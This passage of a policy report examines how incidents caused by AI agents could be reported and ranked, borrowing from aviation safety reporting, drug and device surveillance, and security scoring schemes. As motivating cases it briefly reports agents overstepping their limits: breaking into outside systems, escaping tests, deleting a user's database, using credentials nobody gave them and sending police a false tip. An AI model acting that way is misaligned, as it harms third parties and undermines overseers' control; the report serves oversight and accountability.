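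Congress has been considering something narrower. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another proposal, which lawmakers from both parties introduced amid a series of technology outages. Boards like these study an event afterwards and may produce excellent lessons, but a company with an agent misbehaving in its payment system needs help the same day.

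A separate response body would also start without the contacts and trust that CERTs have built since 1988. It would share many of its cases with CISA, because a break-in by an agent is still a break-in, and staff from both would ask the same victim for the same logs. If one government department paid for it, its funding could nearly lapse, as the CVE program's did in April 2025.

### Relying on an industry alliance

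Industry has moved faster. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the contributors. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

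Under the draft, SAFE's members would report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near-misses. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Believing the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. That clause would have covered Anthropic's tests, in which Claude was told it had no internet access.

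Members would have to keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, or the scaffolding around the model, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it captures everything the agent does. He told Axios that security experts could use these records to work out which controls the industry needs. The records could supply details that public incident databases lack, such as how much access an agent had and which safeguard failed. SAFE would look for recurring failures across members' reports, and the Linux Foundation says it could publish tests and detection rules that any company can reuse.

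The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the comparison combines two separate institutions. NASA's system collects voluntary written reports from pilots, controllers and others, mostly about events that did not end in an accident. Crash investigators read the flight recorders and have legal powers to obtain them. SAFE would depend on members handing over their own recordings.

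SAFE also lacks a protection that helps NASA's system work. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, but Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Companies do share a good deal about attackers, but in those reports they are the victims. A SAFE report would often be an admission that the company's own agent broke into somebody else's system, and its lawyers may be less willing to share that. Even the legal protection for sharing information about attackers is unsettled. In November, infrastructure associations were asking Congress for a ten-year renewal of the law that provides it, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’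 need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

The reporting list is also narrow. The false police tip went through a public form, so it might not count as unauthorised access. Replit's agent deleted its own user's database, which is hard to call a third party's system. Several contributors sell security products, and the draft tries to limit their influence by requiring that no single vendor or industry segment control the findings. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

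### Help for the people an agent has harmed

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This gap is unsurprising given the guidance's intended readers. The guidance's reporting channel for third parties depends on the developer, and victims can use it only after they work out whose agent was involved.

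Suppose the furniture shop's agent logs in to a small timber supplier's ordering system and cancels three deliveries. The supplier sees a login with a valid password and the cancellations, and might suspect a former employee. It can fill in CISA's form, but a cancelled timber order is unlikely to be a priority for an agency concerned with power grids and hospitals. The supplier has never heard of the model's developer, and the shop may think the orders went through normally.

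The three designs would help this supplier to different degrees. SAFE would require a member to notify it, but only if the shop or the developer had joined and somebody had noticed the login. A separate AI body could take the case if the supplier guessed that an AI was involved. Without knowing the cause, the supplier could sensibly call only an existing national team, so it makes sense to put the public contact point there and have AISIRT or a similar group handle cases that turn out to involve an agent. An alliance like SAFE could then supply the logs. The main difficulty would be paying for enough staff to help small businesses with small losses.

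A traceable label would make the first call much easier. Many web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, already send a name and a link to their operator with each request. If the shop's agent did the same, the supplier could identify the shop from its own logs. An agent that had escaped a test might drop the label or never have had one, but most agents used in shops and offices have no reason to hide.

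## What has medicine learned from collecting reports of harm?

Response teams mostly deal with one event at a time. Medicine also collects millions of reports of harm and searches them for patterns that no single doctor or hospital would see.

Medicine has two kinds of system for collecting reports of harm. Hospitals collect reports of errors and near-misses from their own staff to improve how they work. A similar system could show the furniture shop that its staff keep leaving passwords in shared folders. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collect reports about drugs and devices to find dangerous products. Collecting reports about AI models in the same way could show that one version of a model deletes data more often than others.

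Regulators define an adverse event as harm that follows a treatment, whether or not anyone has shown that the treatment caused it. A doctor whose patient has a stroke a week after starting a new drug can report the stroke without proving that the drug caused it. Hospital inspectors use the term more narrowly, for harm that results from medical care. The regulators' broader definition suits early reports about AI agents better, because a customer can see that her records are missing long before anyone can show what deleted them.

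### A system borrowed from aviation

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the Open Secure AI Alliance modelled SAFE on it.

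A pilot who strays below an assigned altitude reports this to NASA on a form with a separate strip for name and contact details. At least two analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot and keeps no record of the name. If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else is responsible. Reports also go into a public database without identifying details.

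If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported it within ten days and qualify for the penalty waiver, which doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The pilot therefore gets confidentiality from NASA and leniency from the FAA.

Confidentiality of this kind would work better for the businesses that use agents than for the companies that develop them. A report that an agent used a password nobody gave it could come from any of thousands of shops, and no reader could guess which one. But only a few companies test frontier models, and a report that agents had escaped through a package server would have identified OpenAI to anyone who followed the news.

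American medicine took up the idea after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The institute encouraged hospitals to collect incident reports because hospitals can fix only the problems that staff notice and describe. In 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed an agreement with NASA to build a version of the aviation system for its hospitals.

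### Keeping reports out of court

Pilots who report a mistake mainly fear the regulator, but nurses and hospitals also fear being sued by the patient. Congress addressed this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets hospitals send reports and analyses to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals and recommends improvements. This material is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence.

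The privilege doesn't cover the facts. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the medical record that shows the dose. The lawyer generally can't get the report in which the nurse told the PSO that two vials looked alike and the ward was short of staff. A similar rule for agents could let an affected party see the logs while protecting the developer's frank discussion of them. Separating facts from discussion would be harder, though, because a developer's analysis often includes new test runs, which are also evidence.

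PSOs also need reports they can compare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality wrote a set of standard definitions and forms, the Common Formats, which cover near-misses and unsafe conditions as well as harm. Hospitals don't have to use them.

### A national collection in England

England's National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003 to collect reports from the whole National Health Service (NHS). It eventually received around two million reports a year, most of which described no harm to the patient. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, began in 2021.

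Such a large collection can show that a mistake that seems isolated happens in many places. In many English hospitals, the wall outlets for oxygen and ordinary air looked alike and were side by side, and staff sometimes connected a patient who needed oxygen to the air supply. Each ward might see this once in several years and blame a careless colleague. A search of the national system found about 200 cases over three years, and in 2016 the NHS told hospitals to cap or remove air outlets they didn't need.

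But two million reports are too many to read closely, so national staff gave individual attention to those of death or severe harm, less than 1% of the total. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had put too much effort into collecting large numbers of reports and too little into investigating them and acting on the results. NASA's analysts do read the reports they receive, but those reports come from far fewer people.

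This criticism is less serious than it was in 2016, because a language model could now read two million reports and group the air-outlet cases even if every nurse described them differently. But somebody would still have to visit the wards, choose a remedy and pay for it.

### How much do hospitals catch?

Reports alone can't show how many events staff failed to report. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services measured this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) by starting with known cases of harm. Reviewers had examined the medical records of a nationally representative sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They found that 13.5% had suffered a serious adverse event and another 13.5% temporary harm. Inspectors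 then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events.

All 189 hospitals in the survey had a reporting system, but staff reported only an estimated 14% of the events. Administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

Of the 40 events that staff did report, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after only five. One report of a familiar problem may not justify a new policy. It is harder to excuse that, for a quarter of events, the staff responsible for patient safety could not access the information.

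The inspectors later repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and the inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%. The hospitals had clearly captured the remaining 35%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later study also counted events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reporting.

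Hospitals still missed events for largely the same reasons. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18% it was not the hospital's practice to record them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm. It also finds that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer investigations led to improvements.

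The shop's staff would probably make the same mistake. An employee who sees that every refund went through has no obvious reason to report anything, even if the agent used someone else's password to do it. In 2012 HHS OIG recommended giving hospital staff a list of potentially reportable events. The shop's list might include "the agent used an account we did not give it" and "the agent wrote to someone who had not contacted us".

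The inspectors' method is as useful to a business as their findings. Someone can read an agent's log later, like a medical record, even if nobody filed a report. If an employee reads 500 randomly chosen runs and finds ten oversteps, only two of which staff had reported, the shop's reporting catches roughly 20% of oversteps. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it would show that a month without reports doesn't prove the agent behaved.

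### What regulators collect

Drug regulators built their reporting systems after the thalidomide disaster. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before doctors made the connection. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, which let doctors report suspected drug reactions to a central office.

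American rules now depend on the product and on who noticed the problem:

| Who noticed | Drugs | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | Must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed |
| Hospital | May report | Must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days |
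| Doctor or patient | May report | May report |

The 30 days start when the manufacturer learns of the event. According to MedTech Dive, the five-day limit applies when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It also reports that the vast majority of device reports come from manufacturers. British rules for reporting to the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, explicitly include close calls. The NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* covers events that "might have resulted" in death or a serious deterioration in health.

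FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The public has been able to search them since 1999 in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 FDA launched AEMS, a single system for all its products, to replace seven databases that together handled about six million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the older systems often published them quarterly. FDA planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May, but in August *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a live database with monthly updates.

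### Most drug reactions go unreported

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir published the standard estimate of how often adverse drug reactions go unreported. They reviewed 37 studies, from 12 countries, that each compared the number of reactions reported with a fuller count, such as one from close monitoring of hospital patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that hospitals and general practices had similarly poor reporting rates.

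Doctors often don't report even the worst cases. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare reaction, often to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The same review cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Such low rates aren't inevitable, since staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

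Harm involving medical devices is also underreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but not identical sets of surveys, and the results varied widely between countries and hospitals.

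Researchers can also measure under-reporting for a single product. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold of two kinds of eye drops with those an active study found per 10,000 doses used. The researchers all worked for the company that makes the drops, which is probably why they had the sales figures. An AI developer could make the same comparison using tasks instead of doses.

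Voluntary reports are still valuable. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* explains that they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that may never appear in a drug trial. Laboratory tests of an agent can also miss rare behaviour.

### Late and incomplete reports from manufacturers

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee timely reports. Dhruva, Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 first reports that FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report.

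| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* begins with the claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total combines about 600,000 reports that were definitely late with about 685,000 that had no usable date, some of which may have been on time. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes the result more accurately. Among the reports with valid dates, 16% were late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

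Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, an infusion pump maker with some of the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records following an inspection in March 2020. Anthropic's searches of old transcripts also led to late discoveries. Punishing every late report equally would discourage such searches, but always accepting this excuse would give companies no reason to check their records promptly. It would help to record when the event happened, when the company first held evidence of it and when somebody recognised it.

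Other delays are harder to defend. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them was breaking down. Reporters at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA.

FDA has kept reports from the public. For about two decades it let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets (alternative summary reports) instead of a separate public report for each event. KFF Health News obtained records for *Hidden Harm* showing that the spreadsheets covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for problems with a stapler could have found few reports and concluded that it was safe.

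The agency ended that programme in 2019 but continued to allow summary reports under exemptions that it never published, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). Kenner describes a new study in The BMJ, which found that 57% of these reports described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11% of the reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

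Summary reports would spare developers from filing thousands of identical forms when an AI agent repeats the same minor overstep. They could work if each one stated how many events it covered and was open to the public. Each summary should be limited to a failure that people already understand, because a new kind of failure could go unnoticed in a total.

### Looking for an unusual pattern

Regulators have millions of reports but no count of how often people use each product, so they need a way to decide what to examine more closely. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem with the same share for all other products.

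In an invented example, a reporting centre for agents has 200 reports about one version of an agent, and 30 of them concern unauthorised deletion. Of its 5,000 reports about all other agents, 150 do.

| | Unauthorised deletion | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This version | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other agents | c = 150 | d = 4,850 | 5,000 |

Deletions make up 15% of the reports about this version and 3% of the reports about the others:

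$$
\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{30/200}{150/5000} = \frac{0.15}{0.03} = 5
$$

The PRR still works despite heavy under-reporting, as long as the under-reporting is even across agents and types of problem. If users report only 6% of every type of problem with every agent, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 5.

In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis, working with British Yellow Card data, proposed three conditions that regulators still widely use: at least three reports of the problem for the product, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product made no difference. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty. The invented version has a chi-squared of about 80 and easily meets all three conditions.

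A combination that meets these conditions is called a signal, meaning that somebody should investigate it. US law requires the FDA to screen its drug reports and publish potential signals. Some signals lead to a new warning on the label, and others turn out to have an innocent explanation. A centre that tracked 50 agents and 20 kinds of failure would have 1,000 combinations to check. By chance alone, a couple of dozen could exceed their expected number of reports by enough to pass the chi-squared threshold, though the other conditions would remove some.

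**A high PRR does not show a high rate of harm**, because the PRR doesn't account for how much people used the product. Suppose the version in the example had carried out 10 million tasks and all the other agents together 20 million. Users would then have reported deletions less often for this version (three per million tasks) than for the others (7.5 per million), despite its high PRR. The PRR is high because users report so few other problems with this version that deletions make up a large share of its reports.

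The PRR is also unreliable when there are few reports. If a little-used agent has only four reports and three concern deletion, its PRR is 25. Bayesian methods, which many regulators use alongside or instead of the PRR, pull such a ratio towards 1 until more reports arrive. This reduces false alarms but can delay a true one. The choice between methods can also cause public disputes. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, attacks a BMJ investigation which alleged that the FDA had disregarded flaws in the algorithm that looks for signals of harm from covid vaccines.

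Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper describes a deletion by the version in the example, and 30 more users remember similar deletions and report them. The agent hasn't changed, but deletions now account for 60 of its 230 reports, and the PRR rises from 5 to 8.7. If the newspaper instead writes about a rival agent and 1,000 of the rival's users report deletions, the comparison group has 1,150 deletions among 6,000 reports. The PRR for the original version falls to about 0.8, which hides a real signal.

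A developer could also lower its PRR for deletions without hiding anything, by encouraging users to report every trivial fault, which would add to b. A centre can partly guard against this by comparing only serious reports, or by checking how the ratio changes from month to month.

### Adding the missing count of use

Researchers who work with MAUDE regularly lack figures on how often a device is used. *Turnpike Catheter failure, causes and mechanisms* examines how one heart catheter breaks, but it gives no failure rate because MAUDE doesn't record every use of the catheter. Comparing manufacturers can also mislead. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, four companies account for 57% of the most serious pump recalls between 2001 and 2017, but a company with a larger market share is likely to have more recalls even if its pumps are no more dangerous.

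Sometimes the manufacturer provides sales figures. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* uses yearly American figures for a gel used in prostate cancer treatment, which make it possible to compare the number of reports with the number of units sold. The count of harmed patients would still be too low, because some events go unreported.

Active surveillance deals with both problems by searching routine records for harm instead of waiting for reports. In 2007 Congress told FDA to build such a system, which became Sentinel. It draws on insurance claims and health records covering well over 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep these records on their own computers in a common format, and FDA sends them all the same program. The program might count how many people started a certain drug and how many of them later went to hospital with a bleed. Each organisation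 runs it and sends back the totals, so FDA usually doesn't need to see any patient's record.

In 2010, FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, as an alternative to warfarin. Doctors soon sent in far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so few reported it, while a bleed on a new drug seemed worth reporting. In an early test of Sentinel, FDA used the pilot version to count hospital visits for bleeding among new users of each drug, and found that bleeding was less common with dabigatran.

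The first analysis barely adjusted for differences between the patients who took each drug. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did adjust for them, and found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. Active surveillance had corrected the false impression left by voluntary reports, but finding the added risk of gut bleeding took a more careful comparison.

Sentinel has been less useful for devices, partly because insurance claims often don't identify the exact model a patient received. Registries can help because they try to record everyone who gets a certain kind of implant. Redberg (2025) argues for more investment in active surveillance and discusses a review that found 46 active European registries for heart and joint devices.

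Developers of AI agents can have better data on how their products are used than drug companies do. A drug company rarely knows what happened after a patient took a pill, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can usually count the tasks and see which tools the agent called. It can also choose a better measure of use than the total number of tasks.

Counting tasks in which an agent had no permission to delete makes it look safer than it is, because it couldn't have wrongly deleted anything in them. If the version with 30 reported deletions in 10 million tasks had permission to delete in only 500,000 of them, its reported rate is 60 per million such tasks. If the other agents had permission in 10 million of their 20 million tasks, their rate is 15 per million. The version now looks four times as dangerous as the others, although it looked less than half as dangerous when the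 calculation used all tasks.

Sentinel's design would also suit competing developers. A coordinator could write one query, such as "count the runs in which a tool failed and the agent then used a credential that it had not been given", and each developer could run it on its own logs and return two numbers without handing over customers' conversations. Because a developer might be tempted to interpret the query in its own favor, the coordinator would need a way to check the answers, perhaps by planting known cases in the logs.

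Developers can't read every customer's logs or see what open-weight models do on other people's machines. Even with a complete log, a developer often can't tell whether the shop wanted a table deleted. Voluntary reports would therefore still be necessary to reveal unknown kinds of failure and to explain what the customer had wanted.

### AI devices in the existing systems

Medical regulators already receive some reports about AI, because the FDA classifies software as a medical device if it diagnoses or helps treat disease. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports under the product codes for standalone software between 2015 and 2019, among 5.1 million reports about all devices. That count includes software without AI and excludes software that is part of a scanner or pump.

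Such a low number could mean that the software is safe, but it could also mean that doctors who follow a wrong suggestion blame their own judgement and never think to report the program. Other evidence gives little reassurance. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found that only three of the 1,357 had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

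The reports that do exist suggest where to look for causes. In 2023 David Lyell and colleagues published an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data fed into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved problems with how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to cause harm. A reporting form for agents should therefore record what material the agent was given and what the staff did with its output, as well as which model it was.

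Existing forms would not make this easy. Manufacturers choose from a list of standard problem codes when they report a device. According to FDA data for May to September 2026, they used the code for a computer software problem 9,388 times, the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem 67,215 times, and the code for cases where no appropriate code existed 14,605 times. A report about an agent that did not malfunction but did something nobody wanted could be filed under any of these codes, and an analyst who calculated a PRR from the software code alone would miss reports filed under the other two.

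### Proposals for a system for AI

Several researchers want to adapt these systems to AI in general. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that regulators can't predict most of the risks of general-purpose models and need reports of what happens after release. They list the choices involved in designing any reporting system: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, how soon, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

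The paper's main recommendation is a two-tier reporting system. The law would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and people could report lesser harms voluntarily. The paper warns that a broad or vague duty would discourage companies from taking part or bury the regulator in poor reports. Experience in medicine supports the second concern, since England's national system received far more reports than its staff could study.

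CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a third reporting route for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. It concludes that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting missed many incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It wants a single federal framework with a standard set of fields. A public route matters more for agents than for most medical devices, because people affected by an agent may never have chosen to use one.

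Both proposals would have the problem that the HHS inspectors found. Gailmard and colleagues want a narrow mandatory tier, but narrow definitions of harm were one reason that hospitals missed half of the events. If the law required reports of "serious harm", a shop owner would have to decide whether three cancelled timber deliveries were serious. The law could instead name events that a person can recognise without judging the damage, such as an agent entering an account without permission or deleting records it was told to keep. A developer could also search its logs for most of those events, which would give the regulator a second count to compare with the reports.

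## How should reports about agents be ranked?

A working reporting system will bring in more reports than anyone can investigate, so somebody has to decide which reports come first and who should handle them. Doctors and security teams both call this triage. Their ranking methods can give the same AI agent very different priorities, mainly because some rank reports by the harm an event did and others by the harm it could have done.

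### CVSS: a score for a software flaw

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), or CVSS, rates the technical severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eleven questions to score the furniture shop's invoice flaw, which lets a customer see strangers' invoices by changing a digit in a web address.

Five questions concern how an attacker would get in: how far away they could be, what defences they would have to get past, what conditions would have to hold, what kind of account they would need, and how much help they would need from another person. The invoice flaw gets the most severe answer on all five. Needing a customer account doesn't lower the score if anyone can create one.

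The other six questions ask how badly an attack would damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of information, both in the flawed system and in other systems. Here the attack damages only the secrecy of information in the shop's own system. The score is 8.7 (high) if the analyst judges that leaked home addresses are a direct and serious harm, or 6.9 (medium) if the analyst judges the loss to be limited.

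These numbers come from expert opinion. The designers sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. A calculator looks up the score for the group that contains a given set of answers, then adjusts it slightly for the exact answers.

A business can refine the score by adding whether attackers are using the flaw and how much the affected system matters to the business. If it leaves either out, the calculator uses the worst-case value. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, doesn't supply these values because they change over time or differ between businesses. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* reports that more than half of the roughly 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 had high or critical basic scores.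 A team that sorted by those scores alone would have more than 12,000 flaws at the top of its list.

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says CVSS does not measure risk. FIRST excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from CVSS. An analyst can record whether the damaged service can recover, but this doesn't change the score.

### SSVC: a decision tree

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. An SSVC analysis ends in an action instead of a number. The version from CISA (2022) has four questions:

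| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No; a method is public; yes |
| Could they automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control would they gain? | Partial; total |
| How much would essential services and people's well-being suffer? | Low; medium; high |

Each of the 36 possible sets of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same but watching it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw faster. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

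Before anyone exploits the invoice flaw, the outcome is Track. An attacker could easily write a program to count through the invoice numbers, but would gain only limited information, and no essential service depends on the shop's software. Once intruders start copying addresses, the first answer changes and the outcome becomes Attend. Because that answer can change, CISA tells analysts to put a date on it.

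The right decision tree depends on who is deciding. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a coordinator might use one tree to decide whether to decline a report, track it or coordinate a response, and another to decide whether to publish. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages teams to adapt the method but advises them to keep the existing questions and their definitions.

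This would suit agents well, because one severity score could not settle every decision that follows from a report. After the report about password searches, the shop has to decide whether to leave its agent running, restrict it or switch it off. The model's developer has to decide whether to watch for more cases, investigate or withdraw that version of the model.

### The Safety Assessment Code: severity and probability

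Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed a simpler method. VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* explains that the Safety Assessment Code can determine whether staff must carry out a root-cause analysis, including after a near-miss. The VA replaced the handbook that set out the code in March 2023, according to the department's inspector general, VA OIG. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) recommends this kind of ranking to hospitals generally and reprints a modified version of the VA's matrix:

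| How often it may happen | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times in a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in one to two years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in two to five years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in five to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The assessor first rates the actual harm. For harm to people, death or a major permanent loss of function is catastrophic, and an event that injures no one is minor. For property, damage of $100,000 or more is major, and damage between $10,000 and $100,000 is moderate. The assessor then rates the harm that a reasonable worst case would have caused, uses the higher of the two ratings, and estimates how often such an event might happen. The severity rating and the frequency estimate together give a score, and a score of 3 requires a root-cause analysis.

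In one of the foundation's examples, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays show no fractures, so the actual harm is minor. But similar falls have killed patients, so the possible harm is catastrophic and the score is 3.

A catastrophic event scores 3 however rare it is, and a minor one scores 1 however common. The National Patient Safety Foundation says the matrix limits the effect of probability because that estimate is usually the most subjective part of the scoring. It also says one person should score each event within 72 hours, without calling a committee. *Safety assessment code matrix*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, recommends that a team build the matrix beforehand. The team then argues about definitions before anyone has a stake in how a particular event is scored.

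### Three events, ranked three ways

Suppose a triage team at a large developer receives three reports on the same morning. A coding agent deleted one customer's database, at a cost of $50,000. An agent sent the police a false tip, which a filter discarded as spam. A group of agents broke into an outside company, which spent more than $100,000 investigating. The developer sees deletions and break-ins several times a year.

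| Event | CVSS | SSVC, read loosely | Safety code, actual harm | Safety code, possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Does not apply | Track | 2 | 3 |
| False police tip | Does not apply | Track | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Joint break-in | Applies only to the software flaws used | Attend or Act | 3 | 3 |

CVSS scores flaws rather than events, and its questions about access assume an attacker. Those questions have no sensible answers for the deletion or the tip, because no attacker set off either one. If the agents in the break-in exploited a flaw in a server, an analyst could score that flaw as usual, but the score would not reflect that agents exploited it or that they worked together.

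SSVC doesn't strictly apply to the deletion or the tip either, because CISA counts a flaw as actively exploited only when "cyber threat actors" have used it. The table uses a looser test of whether the behaviour has happened in the real world. It also lists both events as not automatable, on the assumption that nobody can trigger them at will. An analyst could reasonably object that an agent is already automated and may repeat its behaviour thousands of times. Rating both events as automatable would raise them to Attend.

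SSVC has another gap when an agent harms people who don't use it. Its question about essential services concerns organisations that rely on the flawed product. Investigating murders is an essential service, but the police don't use the agent that sent the tip. Harm to them counts only under the tree's broader measure of public well-being, where one discarded message barely counts.

The Safety Assessment Code can rank all three events because it doesn't require an attacker, but its medical definitions would need rewriting. The score also depends on who assigns it. A shop that expects a deletion once every few years would score the lost database 1 for actual harm, or 2 if the worst case was a loss above $100,000. The developer would score the same deletion 2 for actual harm and 3 for that worst case, because it sees such deletions across all its customers.

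### Harm done and harm possible

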